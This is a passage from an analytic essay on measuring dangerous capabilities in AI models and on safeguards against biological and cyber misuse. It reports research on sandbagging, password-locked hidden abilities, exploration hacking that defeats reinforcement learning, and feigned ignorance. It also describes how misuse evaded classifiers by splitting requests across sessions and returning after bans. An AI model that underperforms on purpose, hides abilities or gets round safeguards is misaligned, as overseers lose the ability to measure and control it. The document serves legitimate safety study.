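The easiest method is to improve the prompt, perhaps by adding worked examples or giving the model more room to reason. It is also the least conclusive, because when one prompt fails, another might have worked. A company can instead test a helpful-only model, a version that has not been trained to refuse. This removes most refusals, but it measures roughly what the model can do as the company built it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it to be better at causing harm, so its developer needs to know how capable further training could make it.

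Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it tried to find out what the model could do if it did not refuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch. They made a helpful-only version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it to search the web and answer specialist biology questions, and trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

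The biology scores rose substantially after fine-tuning. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the release version scored 0 because it refused, while the fine-tuned model did better than human experts, who score about 20%. It did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat the company's o3 model on one test, by one point, and did worse on the rest.

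The cybersecurity training achieved little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there was no refusal to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Its internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach that level in either field. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

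It is harder to tell how much biology gpt-oss knew beforehand, because the training material included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so some of the improvement may be new learning. That is acceptable in a worst-case estimate, since an attacker can also teach a model, but it makes the result a poor measure of hidden knowledge. The result may also fall short of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

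### Hiding an ability on purpose

To find out whether fine-tuning reliably reveals hidden abilities, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained such models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. The model's score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

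On tasks with long answers, such as writing a computer program, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Fine-tuning on examples from one subject also unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each with a different password.

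The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Fine-tuning on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, made the locked models perform better than Llama 7B but often left them well below their real ability. Testers may therefore underestimate a model that knows more than the people or models available to write the examples.

Testers who can recognise a right answer but not write one can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successes. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did poorly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely found a correct solution. If a model solves one problem in 10,000, a round of 640 attempts has about a 94% chance of containing no success to reward.

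Abilities locked this way may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones, because the researchers added the locks by fine-tuning, which tends to make shallow changes. In a small experiment, unlocking models that had learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data, though still not much.

### Sandbagging

A password-locked model has no motive for doing badly. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test, is more worrying because the model might adapt to whatever the testers try. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two early experiments. In one, researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information, and it did. In the other, they gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. Its score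 fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The first result mainly shows that models can follow such an instruction. The second is more interesting because nobody told the model to fail, although the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat.

A score far below chance can reveal sandbagging. Someone who knows nothing and guesses should get about 100 of 400 four-option questions right, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 8.7. A score of 60 would be more than four standard deviations below that, so the test-taker must have recognised right answers and avoided them. Psychologists use the same method to detect patients who exaggerate memory problems. The method works only if the model answers the questions instead of refusing.

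*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied the test to small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding right answers, and that gives a score near chance. The follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), notes that Llama-3-8B had put 58% of its answers on options E and F. Testers could look for that pattern, but a more capable model could presumably spread its wrong answers evenly.

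Testers can also compare a model's performance under two conditions. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives a model the same kind of task with and without a notice that a high score will lead to the removal of its abilities. If the model does worse with the notice, the testers have evidence of sandbagging without having to know its full ability in advance. But a model that suspects a test in both conditions could underperform in both, and the comparison would miss it.

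*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic exercise so far, a game between two teams. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had to identify the sandbaggers. After 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and probes, it had classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models.

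In the next round, the second team could also train the models. Training on a single correctly answered test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. The team still classified only two of the five correctly, because the same training sometimes improved honest models too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging before a test, even though it is unreliable for detecting it.

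Training the models not to refuse did not restore their performance, so a helpful-only model could still hide what it knows. Taylor and colleagues suggest that such training might even cause the problem by accident, if it replaced open refusals with quiet failures. The game is weaker evidence about models that reason about whether to underperform, because the first team directly trained its models to do so.

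Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, looked at models that follow a strategy for resisting reinforcement learning. In the method they used, the model attempts the same question several times, and the training signal for attempt i depends on how its reward compares with the average:

A_i ∝ r_i − mean(r)

If every attempt is wrong in the same way, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. In tests on WMDP's biology questions, a model trained to give varying wrong answers recovered from 25% accuracy to over 50%, while one trained to choose answers by a fixed rule unrelated to the question did not improve.

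Fine-tuning on correct examples does not depend on the model's own attempts. In one experiment, a model that underperformed on WMDP biology questions when it saw signs of an evaluation went from 80% to 98% after ten steps of this fine-tuning. The model had a search tool, and its starting score of 80% means that it was hiding only a small part of its ability. The models also wrote about their strategy in their reasoning, which made them easy to catch, but future models might not reveal their strategy this way.

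The type of task also affects how easily a model can hide an ability. Jang and colleagues found that models had more trouble resisting training on programming tasks that give partial credit than on multiple-choice questions. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference without training. Models given reasons to fail sometimes wrote that they would underperform, then produced correct code anyway. Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge are popular because they are cheap and safe to publish, but they seem to be among the easiest tests to fail on purpose.

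### Refusing and pretending not to know

A model that says "I won't help with that" is open about its refusal, and a tester can set the question aside. A model that knows the answer but says "I don't know" or deliberately answers wrongly has made a false statement. If the model in the opening example had picked wrong answers to the 600 questions instead of refusing them, it would still have scored 32%, but the tester would have had 1,000 answers and no sign of a problem. After correcting for guessing, the tester would have concluded that the model knew about 9% of the material, even though its 400 honest answers alone imply at least 29%.

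Models do sometimes behave this way. *Refusal Steering* (2025) lists "feigned ignorance/amnesia" as a type of refusal. In one example, a model asked to explain evolution replies that it is "drawing a blank". The Chinese models described earlier are a documented case, since they stated falsehoods about the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes also gave the correct facts.

The best evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from Jang and colleagues, who gave leading models questions from WMDP and a virology test. When the models were told only that they were in training, most replies were honest, but some models refused or knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid disclosing harmful information. Jang and colleagues used another model to judge these motives from the written reasoning, so some may be misclassified. When they also gave the models a reason and a strategy for underperforming, accuracy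 fell by up to 58 percentage points in Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These larger drops show that the models can underperform when prompted, but are little evidence of how often they would do so unprompted.

An open refusal is much easier to work with than a wrong answer given for safety reasons. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, argue that plausible but misleading answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. They may be right about attackers, but a vaccine researcher who asks a similar question would also get the misleading answer, with no warning to check it, and the company would lose its ability to measure what its own model knows.

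### Does knowledge in a model help a person?

Even a perfect measurement of a model's knowledge would not show how much a person could do with it. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But experts wrote those questions, using many technical terms, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

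Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, they randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a real laboratory without instruction, four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had to learn five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the companies' safety classifiers.

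The main outcome was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. AI made no significant difference to any single task either. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.059). People in the AI group also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish it.

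These numbers are too small to rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the main outcome runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the range of plausible values (0.74 to 2.62) includes the possibility that AI didn't help.

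The trial is still evidence against the largest predicted effects. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the results surprised many experts. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, more than twice the share they expected for the internet group.

Tasks done on a screen gave a very different result. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. The study included only 57 people, 10 of whom did all the written and multiple-choice tasks.

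One explanation for the difference is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, as Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something would suggest. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial seem to have found the same, since both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

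But the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before starting work at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested several others and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. Of those, 12 succeeded at the hands-on step, or 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group. Still, a model can work out the right pieces from the sequences alone, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

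That is the main reason the trial cannot settle the question for current models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. More practised users with better models might do better, and how much better depends partly on how far manual skill limits them. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection.

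Automation could also reduce the need for a skilled person. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. A simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in a real laboratory, but it measures what the model can do without a person, which a trial of novices following written advice does not.

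Another randomised trial with current models would be more informative, but it would have to be much larger. Researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. That trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. By then, newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

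## Should safety rest on refusal, on ignorance or on control of access?

Developers must decide whether to release a model before anyone knows exactly how much it could help someone cause harm, and researchers disagree about what should make the release safe. Critics of refusal point out that a model that refuses still has the hazardous knowledge. Some researchers would rather keep that knowledge out of the model, and others would make it available only to people with a good reason to have it. Still others think refusal could work much better if it drew on what the model already understands about harm.

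### Refusal over an intact ability

The suppression view holds that if a model keeps a dangerous ability and only refuses to use it, the protection is only as strong as the refusal. This view assumes that the ability survives refusal training and that a determined person will eventually get past the refusal. There is good evidence that much of the ability survives, since fine-tuning on a few examples can restore so much of it. On the other assumption, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. As with GPT-6 Astra's refusals, a safeguard that stops most single attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying.

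Refusal can also fail because the model usually sees one conversation at a time, so it could judge each one reasonably on its contents and still contribute to a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group divided the work among many sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

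Developers combine refusals with classifiers, monitoring and bans, so an attacker has to get past all of them. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same requests. If a model's refusals and a separate classifier each miss 10% of hazardous requests, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same requests. The Latent Guard results suggest that the overlap is incomplete, since that filter caught many requests the model had answered. But a request that looks like ordinary science will probably get past both the refusals and the classifier.

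### Getting a model to act on what it understands

On the elicitation view, a capable model already understands what people want, and alignment means getting it to act on that understanding. Ajeya Cotra set out a version of this view in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, had been trained on a great deal of medical text and could probably have given better health advice than many people. But when asked about symptoms, it tended to continue the text as someone on the internet might. Cotra proposed studying how to get such a model to give the best advice it could.

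She also proposed a test of progress called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is potentially better than one group of people but worse than experts. The less expert group tries to train the model to do the task well without the experts' help, and the experts then judge the result. In biosecurity, for example, people who know little biology could try to draw out a model's judgement of which requests are dangerous, and specialists could check that judgement.

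*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training an AI to report what it knows might fail. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the predicted video looks fine, although the AI's internal state may represent that the diamond is gone. The researchers want to train a "reporter" that reads this internal state and answers the question "Is the diamond still there?" One possible reporter translates what the AI represents, and another works out what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers whenever people can check them, so training on those answers rewards both equally. They differ only when people are fooled, which is when the reporter matters most. The paper does not find a training method that reliably produces the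 first kind of reporter.

A classifier for hazardous requests could have the same problem. If people label its training examples, it may learn which requests look dangerous to the labellers, even when the model's activations contain better information. This would fit Wintermute and colleagues' finding that current systems often refuse routine biology requests and carry out tasks that conceal a hazard, although gaps in the training data could also explain it.

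There is still a good case for elicitation, because models sometimes recognise harm and carry on. Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps that used Claude to play thousands of invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users mentioned serious illness or distress, but stayed in character in its replies. Better elicitation might have stopped those replies. It would have done less to stop the whole operation, because the instructions looked like ordinary role-play and no single exchange revealed the deception.

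Deliberative alignment adds a company's policy to the model's existing knowledge, but the policy contains no information about who is asking or what that person will do with the answer.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The argument for ignorance is that a model cannot reveal what it never learned. A developer who relies on it doesn't have to predict every trick an attacker might use or judge anyone's motives, and the protection remains when someone downloads the model. The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, where models trained on filtered data resisted far more retraining than models that had been made to unlearn dangerous knowledge.

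The main objection to relying on a model's ignorance is that a person can supply the missing information, or a capable model can work it out. The usual reply is that truly dangerous information is hard to obtain, which is more convincing for laboratory know-how than for hacking.

Distillation may be another way around a filter. A developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, and the stronger model's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when those answers contain little about either subject. It attributes this to the new model picking up general reasoning ability, which helps with almost everything.

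If that is right, a company could remove every hacking manual from its data and still acquire much of the skill through distillation. Anthropic also attributes more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Moonshot, the company that removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. It accuses Moonshot of using a network of fraudulent accounts and of training on some of Claude's reasoning. These allegations don't show that distillation contributed to K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the distillation experiments.

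A filter also has to separate hazardous knowledge from useful knowledge, and the biology cases in Anthropic's misuse report suggest that this can be hard.

### Scientists whose aims were unclear

Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research can contribute to vaccines but can also make the virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

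In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. No classifier intervened, because the project aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene. Someone else could use the same finding to learn which gene to keep. A third researcher, whose stated goal was to find new painkillers, used Claude to build a collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them. Some of the molecules could also be a starting point for paralysing agents.

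Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names because identifying them could put them at risk and, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, partly because their aims were uncertain. The scientists' efforts to hide their locations or otherwise obscure what they were doing look suspicious, but Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries, so even a researcher with peaceful aims would have had to hide their location to use it.

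The person asking a model for dangerous information may not know how it will be used. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Even knowing everything such a researcher believed would not have revealed the danger, so a language model can hardly be expected to detect it from the researcher's questions.

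Anthropic could not establish intent in the venom case or in a similar toxin case, so it banned the accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. A rule about location is easy to apply but imprecise. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic chose the five published cases as notable ones, so they show that intent can be unclear but not how often.

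These cases are also a problem for the ignorance view. The venom project needed general skill at designing molecules, which companies also want their models to have for drug discovery. Removing papers about known weapons from the training data would have made little difference.

### Opening the knowledge to some users

Supporters of controlling access think the same knowledge should be open to some users and closed to others, because they assume a provider can learn more about risk from who someone is than from how a question is worded. Anderljung and Hazell argue in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that restricting access to some capabilities will probably become more necessary as AI improves. Anthropic went further after its biology cases, concluding that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. It wants to combine these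 with filters for the most dangerous content, checks on accounts and institutions, and enough stored data to investigate misuse.

A provider can give approved customers more access by removing a classifier, supplying a token that unlocks the answers, or switching on a module that holds the knowledge. All of these methods depend on preventing other people from getting the same access.

Anthropic's own cases show how difficult it is to control access. The chikungunya request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and hid their locations. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so one company's restrictions were only as useful as those of the most permissive model that could do the work. It would also have been difficult to screen out these users by checking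 credentials, because they were real scientists at real institutions.

Ordinary accounts are a poor test of how well a proper vetting programme would work. A reseller can open thousands of accounts under false names, but would find it harder to pass a check on a laboratory's work and staff. Partial restrictions can help too. Classifiers on the stronger Claude models blocked research into how bird flu adapts to mammals, so a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude on the subject used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these weaker models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

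Vetting also gives a company a great deal of power over who may do research. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objects in ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) that companies are making value judgements for a whole society without democratic oversight. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for government to review new models and set standards. Such oversight would answer part of Thickstun's objection, but it would not help a legitimate virologist in a country that the company or its government has excluded.

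### What a developer would have to prove

Each view implies a different kind of proof. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) borrows a method from other industries, in which a company must present a structured argument that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting, where "unlikely" might mean a probability below 0.1% over the period of use. The paper distinguishes four kinds of argument.

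| Argument | Claim about the AI | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. | It fails at tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, even after fine-tuning. |
| Control | It could not cause one with the current safeguards around it. | Neither users nor the AI can get around the safeguards. |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended. | Its good behaviour in tests will continue in use. |
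| Deference | Credible AI advisers consider it safe. | The advisers judge at least as well as people do, and do so consistently. |

An inability argument concerns the most a model can do, so the model's refusals don't count as evidence. Testers first work out how someone could use an unrestricted model to cause a catastrophe, then design safer tasks that the model would have to be able to do for that to work. They fine-tune the model on those tasks and check that it still fails. They also have to show that fine-tuning reliably brings out hidden ability, that the model won't gain the ability later, and that attackers are unlikely to find a much better strategy than the testers did. Clymer and colleagues think the last point could be hard to justify, because users keep finding new ways to combine models with other software.

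OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss come close to this procedure. A filtered model might also pass, but only if it still scored low after someone had tried to teach it the missing material, not just straight after pretraining.

To rely on refusal, a developer needs a trustworthiness argument, an argument that the model won't give dangerous help even though it could. The developer has to test the model's behaviour in a wide range of circumstances and explain why it will stay the same. But millions of users may put more effort into finding weaknesses than the testers did. Testing can also miss rare failures. If one prompt in a million leads to catastrophic help, testers who try 100,000 prompts at random have about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, while users who send 100 million will get such help about 100 times.

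Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could close this gap by eliciting latent knowledge. The developer would argue that the model internally represents whether its actions are safe, then show that it represents them as harmless. Clymer and colleagues expect this to require fundamental research advances. Even a perfect method would not rule out misuse, because a model could represent help with a grant application as harmless and be wrong about the applicant.

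Arguments that rely on classifiers, monitoring and vetting are control arguments. They depend on facts about the model's surroundings as well as the model itself, such as whether outsiders can steal the parameters and whether customers obey the terms of service. Clymer and colleagues want developers to justify such assumptions before assessing the model. Anthropic's cases show why, because a safety case that assumed people in blocked regions could not use Claude would have been wrong.

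Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on the argument from inability at first and to move towards the other arguments as AI improved. Anthropic has already made that move in biology. It says that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give this assurance for its current models.

In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, a later paper by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, testers measure how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and a numerical model turns that effort into an estimate of risk. The safety case therefore doesn't have to show that safeguards never fail. This is more realistic, but the estimate also depends on how much the AI helps someone who evades the safeguards, and the trial of novices in a laboratory left that very uncertain. According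 to the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore documentation inspired by safety cases.

### One model for two groups of users

In practice, developers combine these approaches. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the research organisation GovAI, identifies five practices at three levels. The first two columns of the table follow the survey, and the others apply evidence from earlier sections.

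| Practice | Level | When the developer serves the model | When anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Model | Users can still put missing information in the prompt. | Users can also fine-tune the model on it. |
| Post-training, including refusal | Model | Attackers have to get past it with prompts. | Anyone with the skill can train it away. |
| Monitoring | Deployment | The developer can block requests and ban accounts. | The developer sees nothing. |
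| Access control | Deployment | Different users can have different permissions. | It ends when the developer publishes the parameters. |
| Evaluation before release | Governance | The developer can correct a mistake later. | The developer cannot take the model back. |

Access control separates Claude Fable 5.2 from Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards and different users. This arrangement began with their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that they also shared a base model, with the less restricted version reserved for a small group of partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public version, but released one less than three months later.

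Fable's safeguards mostly work by sending flagged questions to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. The user still gets a reply, so this may annoy fewer researchers than a refusal would. But it is only as safe as the weaker model, and Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus application.

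Security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one verification programme, and life scientists can apply for advanced capabilities through another. The safeguards probably have little effect on most users' work. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. That small difference doesn't show how the safeguards affect virologists, whose questions they are much more likely to flag.

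By default, Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. Eligible customers can opt out until Anthropic has a system that can monitor conversations stored on their own infrastructure. The exception is understandable for companies with confidential data, but it makes misuse harder to detect in the meantime. The chikungunya platform had used a service without data retention to hide what its customers were asking.

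At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters are better. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure safety and security keep up with development. Fable 5.2 remains available. The pause concerns general release, so it does not by itself rule out access for vetted users or use inside the company.

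Amodei announced a separate delay in training at the same time. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and the security of its parameters. That security matters for every safeguard outside the model, because anyone who stole the parameters could run the model without those safeguards.

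The release pause is a voluntary version of a rule that Amodei wants in law. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. By tying release to its filters, Anthropic is relying on control of access, without claiming that the new models lack dangerous knowledge or that their refusals would be enough.

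### After the developer publishes the model

Amodei writes that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. That is largely true of a model that runs on a company's own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can build the same safeguards, but users can remove them.

Control arguments mostly fail for open-weight models. Trustworthiness arguments do too, because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave after someone has retrained it. The developer therefore has to argue inability, by showing that the model would not be dangerous even if a skilled person removed its refusals and taught it what it lacked. Filtering can help if the missing knowledge is scarce. Refusal can still prevent misuse by people who don't bother to remove it.

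A developer might instead argue that the release adds little to the danger. Clymer and colleagues define an AI system as causing a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without it. OpenAI made a similar comparison for gpt-oss, noting that another open-weight model already did about as well on most of the biology tests. The comparison is reasonable for a single release, but every developer can make it. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases can greatly increase the danger even if no single release seems responsible.

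Some people would rather control access to the models. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommends that governments prevent malicious actors from removing the safeguards on powerful AI, for example by limiting the open release of the most powerful models. Such limits would hinder outside researchers, who need open models for much of their work on refusal and unlearning. A limit in one country would also not bind developers in another.

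Open-weight models also limit how long restricting access to closed models can work. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In hacking, the gap has recently been shorter. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June 2026, and by early December anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests on simulated networks. Restricting Mythos 5 therefore gave defenders at most six months to fix systems that a model of that ability could break into.
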